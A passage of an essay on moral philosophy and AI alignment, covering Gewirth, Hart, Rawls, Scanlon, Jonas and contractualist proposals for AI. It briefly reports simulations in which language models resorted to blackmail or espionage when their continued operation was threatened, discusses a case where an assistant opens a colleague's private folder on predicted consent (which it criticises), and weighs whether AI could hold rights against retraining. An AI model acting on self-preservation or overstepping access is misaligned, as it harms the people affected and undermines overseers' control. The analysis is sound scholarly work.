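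Beyleveld advises treating whatever behaves like an agent as one, as a precaution. Albert can't directly observe that Brenda is an agent, and her behaviour is no better evidence of agency than the same behaviour in an android. If he wrongly treats an agent as a thing, he violates its rights, whereas wrongly treating a thing as an agent is not something the principle absolutely forbids.

By this reasoning, a sufficiently agent-like AI would have rights against us. Developers who deceived it during a test, or retrained it against its will, would have to show that they were protecting something at least as important, such as by preventing deaths. Saving money probably would not be enough. What counts as harm might also be different for an AI, since deleting a system may not end its life if someone keeps a copy. Kornai and colleagues accept that AI systems could have such rights. They compare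 monitoring a system's thoughts with using a baby monitor, and say that the system should have privacy once it can argue cogently that it has a right to it.

Babies pose a larger problem for a theory based on agency. Beyleveld holds that only agents can have generic rights, because only they can release others from the corresponding duties. Human beings who don't behave like agents get weaker protection, partly because they might be agents after all. In a conflict, he would multiply the importance of each interest by a precautionary probability, which is 1 for anything that behaves like an agent and less than 1 for anything else. A newborn's interest would therefore count for less than an equally important interest of an AI that behaves like an agent. Yet the newborn's need was the clearest case of one that gives people a reason to act.

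Machines would also have to recognise us as agents. The formal proof contains a lemma that anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is an agent from everyone's standpoint, but the lemma doesn't provide a way to detect agents. Kornai suggests building this ability into machines or trying to prove that a rational agent needs it, and admits that he doesn't know how the proof would go.

### Whether a proof can make a system act

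An AI that is an agent, recognises people as agents and accepts the proof may still ignore its conclusion. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with contradictions all the time. Someone who takes another slice of cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't" understands the reason not to and does it anyway.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can behave this way too. In simulations by Anthropic researchers, many leading language models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Some acknowledged the ethical constraints and then violated them. The scenarios were artificial, and the models were not given a proof of Gewirth's principle, but the results show that a system can state a norm correctly without following it.

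Kornai answers that more rational machines would restrain the others. He hoped for a further theorem, that no system of logic could prove more than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle. In his view, machines that respected the principle would then have an advantage over those that did not. But the theorem would guarantee only that the most capable machines could prove the principle, and a machine could prove it without obeying it. Kornai's conclusion follows only if disobeying the principle makes a machine less capable, and a proof about systems of logic can't establish that.

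Benzmüller and colleagues propose a design in which a planner of any kind suggests an action, and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against an encoded theory before the system carries it out. That theory could be Gewirth's principle. The system would obey because engineers had built it to, so the design gives up Kornai's hope that reason alone would be enough. The engineers would also have to translate real situations into the reasoner's symbols. The proof doesn't help with the hard part of that task, which is judging such things as whether a particular email would damage someone's well-being.

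### The 2023 plan and the provers of 2026

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori proposed to develop AI inside a sandbox where it could do nothing except prove theorems. It would have restricted access to outside information, and its only output would be verified proofs. Each system would combine a part that optimises, which they compared to Hume's "passions", with a part that reasons, and researchers would test which should control the other. Developers would work through four series of problems:

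1. understanding formulas;
2. solving mathematical problems stated in English, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad;
3. proving theorems, from nineteenth-century mathematics to current research problems;
4. moral reasoning.

AI systems can now do much of what the first three series required. In his 2014 paper, Kornai cited the formal proof of a theorem about finite groups as a great achievement. It had taken 15 people six years and about 170,000 lines of code. By late 2026, AI systems were finding proofs of research-level theorems themselves and writing them in a form a computer can check.

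This progress came from outside the sandbox, much of it from general-purpose models that people also use to write software and carry out tasks online. The ability to prove theorems therefore came with many other ways of affecting the world. Kornai and colleagues expected a "safety dividend", in which more rational systems would also be safer. Skill at mathematics can't by itself confirm this, because a system can be excellent at deriving conclusions without being disposed to act on them.

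The fourth series has not become easy in the same way. Kornai and colleagues acknowledged that its problems have no generally accepted solutions and suggested asking for proofs relative to a chosen ranking of moral principles. A powerful prover can supply such proofs but not the ranking.

Theorem provers could still advance the debate about Gewirth. The source code describes the premise linking "good" to "ought" as the weakest its writers had found so far, and a modern prover could search for a weaker one. Researchers could also encode "ought" so that it specifies who ought to act, then use a prover to look for a model in which Albert values his freedom and Brenda owes him nothing. Such a model would show that Gewirth's conclusion does not follow from those premises, and his defenders would have to say what else an agent is committed to.

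## Goods that everyone needs in contract theories

Gewirth tried to show that Albert already owes Brenda something because he values his own freedom. Contract theorists ask what the two would agree to. Thomas Hobbes thought Albert should keep the agreement because it makes him safer. John Rawls thought it binds him because its terms are fair, and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought it binds him because he could justify its terms to everyone they affect. Philosophers often call Hobbes's kind of theory contractarianism and Rawls's and Scanlon's kind contractualism, though usage varies.

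For Hobbes, the need to survive motivates people to agree to a social contract, while for Rawls and Scanlon, what people need helps determine which terms are fair.

### Survival as the motive

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined people living without a government. They are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. They want the same scarce things and can't trust one another, so each has a reason to strike first, and nobody plants crops that someone else will take. Hobbes concluded that reason tells people to seek peace, and to give up their freedom to do as they like if others will do the same. He thought they also need a ruler with the power to punish, because promises alone won't make people comply.

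Hobbes's argument needs no moral premise. He argues that if you want to live, you ought to seek peace, and he thought nearly everyone wants to live. The same motive limits what people can give up by agreement. He held that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill them, even a lawful executioner, because no one could gain from such a bargain.

Hobbes also discussed a "fool" who keeps agreements only when doing so benefits him. He answered that people who break their word can't count on others to protect them once they are found out. This is a good reason to keep agreements, but only for people who need protection.

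### Hart's five facts

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a more modest conclusion from the same starting point. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he defended the view that laws need not satisfy any moral demand to be laws. But he found some good sense in the natural law tradition. He argued that if people want to go on living together, certain plain facts about them give them reason to have certain rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law. *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) connects these rules with his idea of "natural necessity", a necessity that depends on what human beings and their world happen to be like.

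| Fact about human beings | What it gives them reason to have | If one party is invulnerable and far stronger |
|---|---|---|
| They can easily hurt and kill one another | limits on violence | it needs no such protection, but others need protection from it |
| They are roughly equal in power | mutual restraint and compromise | it can get its way without compromise |
| Their altruism is limited | rules of forbearance | everything depends on how much it cares about others |
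| Resources are limited | some form of property | it may still want land or energy, and can take them |
| Their understanding and self-control are limited | penalties for those who cheat | others can't make it pay a penalty |

Hart knew that the facts could have been different. He pointed out that some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If people were like this, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would disappear. He also observed that people are roughly equal, since even the strongest person has to sleep. People who were much stronger than everyone else and needed less rest would have a lot to gain from aggression and little from compromise. He thought the effect of inequality could already be seen in international law, since states are so unequal that organised penalties don't work between them as they do between citizens.

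An AI system that could keep copies of itself in many places, and was much more capable than the people around it, would resemble Hart's exceptional people. Human beings would have as much reason as before to keep the peace with one another, but the system would not need to join them in order to survive. It might still gain from cooperation, but only while it needed people, for example to run power stations. Its designers could try to keep Hart's facts true of it by ensuring that people could always shut it down. That would give the system a reason for restraint, but an engineering failure could remove that reason.

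The argument has the same gap among human beings. Hart conceded that a society can survive while protecting only some of its members, as slave societies did. Slaves were as vulnerable as their masters but couldn't force them to bargain. A newborn is in an even weaker position, since it has nothing to offer and can't threaten anyone.

### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls wanted an agreement in which nobody could benefit from being strong. Behind the veil of ignorance, people don't know what advantages they have, so they can't press them. They also don't know what they want from life, so they need some other basis for choosing. Rawls's answer was primary goods, which he described as "things that every rational man is presumed to want". They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions of self-respect. People can prefer more of these to less without knowing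 their own aims.

He argued that people choosing in this way would adopt two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in their later wording. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The last condition is called the difference principle.

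The difference principle resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls thought this cautious rule made sense behind the veil because people there can't estimate their chances of ending up in one position or another, care relatively little about gains above a secure minimum, and would find some of the alternatives, such as slavery, intolerable. The economist John Harsanyi replied that people who don't know who they will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

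Primary goods are not exactly requisites, since a monk can live and flourish on almost no income. In later work Rawls stopped relying on what rational people want and described primary goods as what citizens need to cooperate as free equals, pursue a plan of life and act from a sense of justice. This brings the list closer to need, but the goods now get their value from an ideal of citizenship, which someone could reject. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he also allowed that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might take priority over even the basic liberties, at least where people can't understand or use their rights unless those needs are met. Shue had already reached a similar conclusion by considering what a person needs to enjoy a right.

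### Sen's objection

Suppose two people each have an income of £100, and one of them has to spend £40 on a wheelchair and personal care. They are equally well off when measured in primary goods. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that the difference principle gives the disabled person neither more nor less because of the disability. Utilitarians may do even worse, because if the disability also reduces the happiness this person gets from each extra pound, they will give the money to someone who would gain more happiness from it.

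Rawls had written that hard cases could "distract our moral perception" by making us think about people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answered that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends well beyond disability, because people need different amounts of food, clothing and medicine depending on their health, climate, work and even body size. Sen called the result of ignoring these differences "a partially blind morality". He traced it to a kind of fetishism, in which Rawls valued goods themselves rather than what they do for people. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities instead.

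Rawls later replied more fully that he was working out principles for people who can cooperate in society over a whole life, and that legislators could deal with illness and injury afterwards, once they knew how common various conditions were and what treatment would cost. An index of primary goods could then include medical care that restores people to full participation. He also denied that he had ignored capabilities, saying he had chosen the goods to suit the abilities citizens need.

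This works fairly well for someone who breaks a leg. It does much less for a person whose disability will always prevent them from working, because treatment can't restore a capacity they never had. Rawls did not deny that society owes such people something, but he left them out of the agreement that sets its basic terms because he thought of society as a scheme of cooperation between people who all contribute. The theory therefore still assumes that everyone in the agreement has something to bargain with, even though the veil hides their bargaining power.

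### Scanlon and reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon did not use a veil of ignorance. He held that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that someone could reasonably reject. People in his theory know who they are, but they want to find principles that others who share this aim could also accept.

Scanlon tests a principle by comparing the burdens it would place on people in different positions with the burdens of the alternatives. He does not want this comparison to depend on each person's peculiarities, so he uses what he calls generic reasons, which people have because of their position. For example, anyone trapped under a beam has a strong reason to want help, whatever their tastes. Requisites therefore enter his theory as grounds for objecting to a principle. A principle that let passers-by leave people under beams would be open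 to a much stronger objection than one that required passers-by to spend ten minutes helping.

Scanlon separated needs from preferences in a 1975 article, "Preference and Urgency". A man might be willing to give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but it doesn't follow that others have as much reason to help with the monument as to help him eat. Scanlon concluded that people judge one another's claims by an objective standard of well-being. Sen agreed that such standards matter but found Scanlon's categories "too pure", because whether someone is hungry and what they enjoy can both count.

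Scanlon also refused to add up small complaints. In his best-known example, a technician, Jones, is trapped under fallen equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon held that the rescuers should not wait, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. By the same reasoning, a whole city's headaches cannot outweigh the kidney patient's need, which the weighted formulas for need could not rule out.

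Critics say that the contract is redundant. If people can reject a principle permitting torture because torture is agonising, the agony already explains why torture is wrong. Scanlon could accept that the agony is the reason against torture and say that his theory instead explains how to weigh one person's reasons against another's. The theory is more useful when people's reasons conflict than in cases of plain cruelty.

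Fair-terms theories account for the powerless better than Hobbes's theory does. Someone can object to a principle on behalf of a newborn, and a slave's complaint counts in full however weak the slave is. But these theories give up Hobbes's answer to why anyone should comply. Rawls relied instead on people's sense of justice, and Scanlon on their wish to be able to justify themselves to others. A powerful AI system would act on such an agreement only if its developers had somehow given it a similar motive.

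### A Rawlsian car

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's argument into a program for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision. The car first estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action. It then chooses the action that a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. Leben followed Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin, so the car compares the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action where it is highest.

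Suppose the car can do A or B, and three people are at risk.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The rule selects B. The first person gains a 5% chance of surviving, and the other two lose 60% each. (These are percentage points.)

Leben's own premise counts against this choice. A self-interested person who is equally likely to be any of the three has a 2.00 ÷ 3, or about 67%, chance of survival under A and only 28% under B. Rawls's reasons for caution don't apply either, because the car has estimated the chances and what people stand to gain above the minimum is their lives. Rawls also meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, and deciding how people share wealth over a lifetime is very different from deciding whether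 a car should swerve.

B is no easier to justify if we refuse to add people's interests together. On Scanlon's approach, we compare the first person's complaint about losing 0.05 under A with the second person's complaint about losing 0.60 under B. Someone who is already badly off may have a stronger claim to each unit of safety, but that claim would have to be twelve times as strong to justify B.

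Sen had noticed in 1979 that rules of this kind ignore both how much people lose and how many of them lose it. He showed that, under some standard conditions, a more modest rule leads back to the extreme one, even though it gives the worse-off person priority only when the interests of exactly two people are at stake. Suppose one person is at 1 and ten others are at 10. Raising the first person by 0.1 and lowering one of the others to 3 affects only two people, and the worse-off one gains, so the change counts as an improvement under the modest rule. After ten such steps, one for each of the others, the first person is at 2 and everyone else is at 3. Every step counted as an improvement, yet one person has gained 1 unit and the others have lost 70 between them.

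In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geoff Keeling argued that there is reason to reject Leben's answer to how a car should distribute risks of harm. Leben later defended maximin at book length in *Ethics for Robots*, where he treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested organisms and argues that Rawls's theory leads to the best solution. He wants engineers to work on that problem directly instead of copying human moral intuitions. This gives him a reply to anyone who objects only that B feels wrong. It doesn't answer the objection from self-interest, because people deciding in advance how cars should behave would have a selfish reason to prefer the rule that more than doubles their chance of survival.

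A rule for real traffic also has to handle many small risks. Researchers in Munich have proposed an approach based on the ethics of risk, which evaluates many options instead of giving a yes or no. Franziska Poszler, one of the researchers, told Presseportal that relying solely on traditional ethical theories had led to a dead end, since in many situations a car can't avoid violating some principle.

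### What people chose behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose, and researchers can partly test this. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought they were people. Some members had fields with many trees and others had fields with very few.

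Each participant had to choose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping those with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Participants in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

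| Study | Recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | played as a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | principles labelled only "A" and "B" | no significant effect |

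An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely than informed people to choose the principle that helps the worst-off. For example, if half of an informed group chose that principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of a group behind the veil chose it.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In Study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more under the other principle. Among them, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now have earned more under the other principle, only about 30% in either group kept their choice. The first three studies support Rawls's prediction that people would still endorse their choice once the veil was lifted.

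Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In Study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. They concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. That may be right, but someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged would probably call the choice fair, so participants could have thought of fairness only after deciding. In Study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group but were not significantly more likely to help the worst-off. The effect on choices may depend on explicitly describing some players as "disadvantaged".

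The studies offered only two principles, and the stakes were small. Nobody needed the trees, and participants stood to lose only part of a £1.50 bonus, which the researchers eventually paid everyone in full. Earlier experiments that offered more options found support for a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises the total above it. This principle is close to what a theory of basic needs would recommend, and it would be worth offering to people who choose principles for AI.

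### Fair processes as a source of principles

Even if everyone behind the veil had chosen the same principle, we would still need a reason to let their choice govern an AI system. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) give a contractualist reason in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that two popular targets, aligning AI with human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because neither specifies enough about what a system should do when it affects many people in many settings. For example, "be harmless" doesn't determine how a program should share out scarce hospital appointments, since every schedule leaves someone waiting.

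Gabriel and Keeling's deeper objection is that these targets have the wrong kind of justification. A letting agent's program might do what the agent intends and still treat applicants in a way that nobody could defend to them. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the right target is the principles that emerge from fair processes, because people with different beliefs about value could then accept the result as justified.

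In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov similarly argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give a system's answers enough legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on these methods by learning principles from the reasons people give. It evaluates these principles partly by Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires a constitution to be acceptable to everyone it governs.

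It is hard to appeal to fair processes without relying on needs, even though the appeal seems to avoid having to agree on a list of them. People who are hungry or afraid can't take part in a process on equal terms, so a fair process requires that participants already have certain things, such as food and safety. Infants and people with severe dementia can't take part at all, so someone has to decide what to claim for them, and the obvious basis is what they need. Two fair processes could also produce different principles, and it would be reasonable to prefer the one that left fewer people without necessities.

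### Approximating an agreement

Gathering everyone affected by a decision is usually impossible, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate what people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when the decision matters more. A system could bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, or follow a rule that sums up earlier agreements. Following a rule takes little effort and usually works well enough. But suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., and on New Year's Eve every neighbour has been invited to a party and is happy for it to go on late. A system that treated the rule as a rough summary of what neighbours would accept could recognise that an exception is justified.

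To say what counts as the best agreement, Levine and colleagues use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each person, take the difference between how well off they would be under an arrangement and how well off they would be without any agreement. Then multiply these gains together:

mutual benefit = gain₁ × gain₂ × ... × gainₙ

The system should pick the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the effort of using it. Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 5, with benefits measured in the same units. In an ordinary case, the rule might yield a benefit of 10 and the simulation 12, so the rule has the higher net benefit, 9 compared with 7. In an unusual case where the rule yields only 2 and the simulation still yields 12, the simulation has the higher net benefit, 7 compared with 1.

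Multiplying gains favors balanced outcomes, since gains of 5 and 5 give 25 while gains of 9 and 1 give 9. It also avoids Leben's result. If certain death is the baseline in the collision, A scores 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.162 and B scores about 0.023. But two losses multiply to a positive number, so one has to rule out arrangements that leave people worse off than no agreement would. A single person who neither gains nor loses also reduces the product to zero, so the answer depends on who counts as a party.

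A more serious problem is that the formula gives more to people who would do well without an agreement. Suppose Albert and Brenda can produce 10 units of food together. Alone, Albert could produce 6 and Brenda nothing. The formula gives Albert 8 and Brenda 2, because the product of their gains is highest when each gains 2. If Brenda needs 3 to stay healthy, this bargain leaves her ill. If Albert could produce 10 alone, they would make no agreement because there would be nothing to gain. The formula is a numerical version of Hobbes's theory, and it has the same weakness when one party is much stronger than the rest.

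Levine and colleagues note that their approach could use a different standard, such as Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary on the psychological version of the theory, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version built around impartial deliberation. This version would stop Albert from profiting from Brenda's weakness and let her need for food count as a reason for giving her more.

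### The colleague's private folder

Levine and colleagues tested their idea on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote prompts that told a model to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between these methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. A minimal prompt asked only for a yes or no. The main test had 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring one person a small benefit and risk serious harm. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone involved.

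All the methods did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models that followed rules did poorly, while those that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the most text. Models that chose their own method were also accurate, and the amount of text they produced fell between the other two. The improvement was clearest in o4-mini, the smallest model.

"Right" here means matching the labels that the researchers assigned, which favoured breaking the rule in every hard case. In the negotiation prompt, the researchers told models to find the outcome that maximised mutual benefit, the same standard they used for the labels. The high scores therefore show that models can apply this standard when told to, but give no evidence that the standard is correct.

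The difficulty is clear in one of the hard cases, in which an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project. The email is in a private folder belonging to Chloe, who is away and can't be reached. If the project is saved, she will share in a $1.2 million bonus pool and keep her job for two more years. The labelled answer is that the assistant should open the folder, because she would agree if it could ask her.

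Chloe might agree in this case, but Scanlon's question is about the general principle that assistants may enter private folders whenever they predict the owner's consent. She has a good reason to reject that principle, since assistants will sometimes predict wrongly and she would never know which of her messages were safe. The prompt excluded this reason with an instruction to assume that the model's answer would not necessarily set a precedent, an assumption that is false for a system that handles thousands of similar cases.

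The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished reasoning alone about what others could accept from arguing with them, when they can object. He favoured real discussion with the people affected. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes Levine's proposal as fitting a "soft" version of this approach, in which the system models those people's objections in advance. It also reports that simulations by current language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. A simpler remedy in Chloe's case would be for her employer to ask staff in advance which folders an assistant may open in an emergency, so that the assistant has a real agreement to follow.

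## The survival of humanity as the first value

Every agreement, including one about private folders, needs people to make it. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that moral philosophers had always taken the existence of people for granted. Commands such as "love thy neighbour" concern people who are alive at the same time and can affect one another. That assumption was reasonable when people could wear out a field or burn a city but could not do lasting damage to the earth or threaten humanity's survival. Jonas thought that modern technology had ended this security and created a new duty to make sure that humanity continues.

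### Jonas's imperative

Jonas worded the duty in several ways, including "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He also wrote of the permanence of "genuine" human life, so keeping people alive in a drugged stupor would presumably not fulfill the duty.

He contrasted this with Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow. For example, nobody can consistently will that everyone make false promises, because people would then stop believing promises. Jonas argued that a test of consistency does not protect the future. A generation that used up the earth for its own comfort, leaving no generations after it, would act wrongly, but its plan would contain no contradiction.

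Jonas's imperative comes before Kant's in the sense that it requires the existence of a community of rational agents, to which Kant's then applies. Jonas thought his imperative held even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He addressed it to governments because private choices can rarely endanger the species.

A principle can presuppose something without making it a duty. The rules of chess presuppose chess players, but nobody has to ensure that there will always be some. Jonas saw that his imperative needed a separate ground, which he said "can only be metaphysical".

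Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, explains why theories of justice between generations need something like this imperative. If people owe decent conditions only to future people who will actually exist, a generation that badly damages the planet wrongs its descendants, but one that makes the planet uninhabitable wrongs nobody. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the people choosing principles of justice care about their descendants, but that assumption doesn't explain why they should.

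The imperative also avoids a puzzle that the British philosopher Derek Parfit raised. A large change in economic policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a century or two everyone alive would owe their existence to it. It is hard to see how they could complain that the policy had wronged them. The puzzle does not arise for Jonas because he holds that our duty is to ensure that there are human beings, whoever they are.

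### Three grounds for the imperative

Jonas first tried to derive the duty from economics. He argued that people have economies because they need food and have to provide for children who will outlive them. He concluded that economic activity should not destroy the possibility of future economic life. Tiarsmith replies that twenty male sailors stranded on an island could trade with one another without any prospect of children.

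In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas tried to ground the duty to preserve humanity in metaphysics rather than religion. Every organism seeks nourishment and tries to stay alive, so Jonas held that purposes exist in nature and are not just something people read into it. He claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, and that anyone with power over it has a duty to preserve it. Since human beings have this capacity in its highest form, and technology has given them power over their own survival, he concluded that they have a duty to preserve humanity.

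A person who seeks nirvana, a release from all desire, might deny that having purposes is good. Jonas replied that seeking release is itself a purpose. This is true, but it doesn't show that purposes are good in themselves, because someone can have a purpose only in order to be free of purposes, just as a doctor may practise medicine while hoping for a world that doesn't need it.

Tiarsmith's main objection is that the capacity to have purposes makes murder possible as well as kindness. The capacity may be good only as a means, when people use it well. Jonas's premise also covers too much, since bacteria have purposes in his sense and a patient who takes antibiotics kills millions of them. Jonas could rank human purposes far above bacterial ones, but then his argument would rest mostly on that ranking.

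In a later lecture, Jonas appealed to responsibility. Only human beings, as far as we know, can take responsibility for anything, and he thought people intuitively recognise that this capacity has a special value. He admitted this was not a proof. As with his example of the newborn, he had no answer to someone who lacks the intuition.

Tiarsmith rejects all three arguments and offers another in reply to the philosopher Jan Narveson. Narveson argued that a duty to make people happy does not require creating more people, just as a duty to keep promises does not require making more promises. He concluded that humanity's survival is a matter of preference. Tiarsmith answers that a moral principle undermines itself if it is neutral about its own future, and that if there are any obligations, one of them must be to preserve the possibility of obligation.

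This reply is mistaken because a principle can be valid even when there is no one for it to apply to. "Keep your promises" can bind anyone who ever makes a promise, even if nobody makes another one. On an empty planet, nobody could follow or break the principle, but it would not have become false.

### Five things humanity needs

Hou and Green start from Jonas's idea that humanity must exist and ask what its existence requires. They propose five values as a target for AI:

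1. **Survival:** people need food, shelter and health, and protection from disasters.
2. **Sustainable intergenerational existence:** they need to have children and leave them an environment they can live in.
3. **Society:** they need families to raise them, others to care for them when they are sick, and a division of labour.
4. **Education:** they need to pass on skills and culture, because human beings have few detailed instincts to rely on.
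5. **Truth:** their beliefs have to be accurate enough to keep them alive and to be worth teaching.

Education does for society roughly what having children does for survival, since each lets something outlast the people who are part of it now.

A group needs all five values to continue, but, as with reproduction, not every member has to pursue them. Hou and Green still want a powerful AI system to align with all five, because its effects could reach the whole species. A hermit can live without society, but a system that advises millions of people should not encourage all of them to live without it.

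Values that apply to groups can leave individuals unprotected. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) notes that some communities facing severe scarcity sacrificed elderly people to save resources for members more likely to keep the group alive. It concludes that there is no fixed answer to which practices are more moral. A safer inference is that group survival is not the only thing that matters, since one can understand why a starving band abandoned its old people and still think each of them had a claim to food.

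The problem is worse for the species as a whole. A few thousand people could perhaps keep humanity going, so a plan that killed almost everyone else might still secure its survival. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the word's meaning, suggests that people often think of humanity as something like a corporate body, separate from its members. Such a body can flourish while most of its members do badly. Jonas himself asked whether people may act inhumanely so that humans continue to inhabit the earth, and the five values don't rule out doing so.

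### Evidence that others share the values

Hou and Green find all five values in Aquinas's short passage on natural inclinations. The match is close, but Aquinas did not present these inclinations as ways to preserve the species. Hou and Green also cite Confucius on learning and family life, and Aristotle on the political nature of human beings. They accept that most earlier philosophers left survival implicit. Aristotle, for example, believed that humanity had always existed, so its extinction was unthinkable to him.

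To show modern support for the five values, the paper sorts the 17 United Nations Sustainable Development Goals and the published principles of Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce under them.

| Value | UN goals | Example | Companies (of 5) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 4 | clean water | 4 | IBM: robustness |
| Sustainable intergenerational existence | 5 | climate action | 2 | Salesforce: sustainability |
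| Society | 7 | gender equality | 5 | Microsoft: fairness |
| Education | 1 | quality education | 0 | none |
| Truth | 0 | none | 5 | OpenAI: technical leadership |

Hou and Green explain the two gaps. They argue that all the UN goals depend on truth, because nobody can track progress without accurate measurements. They suggest that companies may leave out education because they assume that educated workers will always be available, or because other departments handle it. These explanations are plausible, but if a value can count as supported even when a list omits it, no list could be evidence against the theory.

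Some of the sorting is also imprecise. Robust software keeps working under stress, which is very different from human survival, and a company can lead its field in technology while lying to its customers. The UN goals mostly concern what kind of society people should have. Many societies that treated women as inferiors lasted for centuries, so the case for gender equality can't be that humanity would die out without it.

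### The argument from absurdity

Agreement among philosophers and institutions would not prove the values correct in any case. Hou and Green also give a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by deriving something absurd from it:

1. Suppose someone takes the opposite view and values human extinction.
2. Human beings are the only organisms known to be capable of moral evaluation.
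3. So human extinction would put an end to valuing.
4. So this person values the end of valuing, which is a contradiction.
5. So people must value human survival.

They defend the other values in the same way. If everyone sought complete isolation, supply chains would collapse and nobody would raise the next generation. If everyone sought falsehood, they would soon drink poison and walk off cliffs. In either case humanity would die out, and nobody would be left to value anything.

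The argument addresses only people who want humanity to go extinct, but someone can reject survival as a value without wanting extinction. A minister who cares only about the next election, for example, may be indifferent to whether there are any people in a thousand years, and the argument gives this minister no reason to change. Such indifference is far more common than a wish for extinction and may well be more dangerous. The argument has an even larger gap when applied to truth, because someone can prefer a flattering story about their ancestors to the real one and still look where they are walking.

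It also isn't contradictory to want valuing to end. An insomniac, for example, wants to stop wanting anything for a few hours. People contradict themselves when they affirm and deny the same thing, but someone can value something now and want there to be no valuing later. Jonas said explicitly that violating his imperative involves no rational contradiction, which is why he looked for a ground in metaphysics. Hou and Green cite him to support the claim that humanity must exist, but defend it with a kind of argument that he thought could not work.

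Even if nobody can value anything unless humanity exists, it doesn't follow that humanity's existence is valuable. Detectives value solving murders and could not solve any if nobody committed them, but they don't have to value murder. Humanity's existence makes cruelty possible as well as kindness. To show that it is good, one has to argue that human life is worth having, and the value of survival then depends on other values instead of coming before them.

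Finally, valuing might continue after humanity is gone. If an AI system could make moral evaluations, the reductio would be no objection to replacing people with machines. People disagree about whether any system can do this, but an argument meant to protect people from powerful AI should not depend on the answer.

### Benatar's case for extinction

The South African philosopher David Benatar holds the view that Hou and Green call absurd. He is an antinatalist, meaning he thinks it is wrong to have children. In a summary that the website For the Love of Wisdom quotes, he writes that coming into existence "is always a serious harm". His argument compares existing with never existing.

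| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
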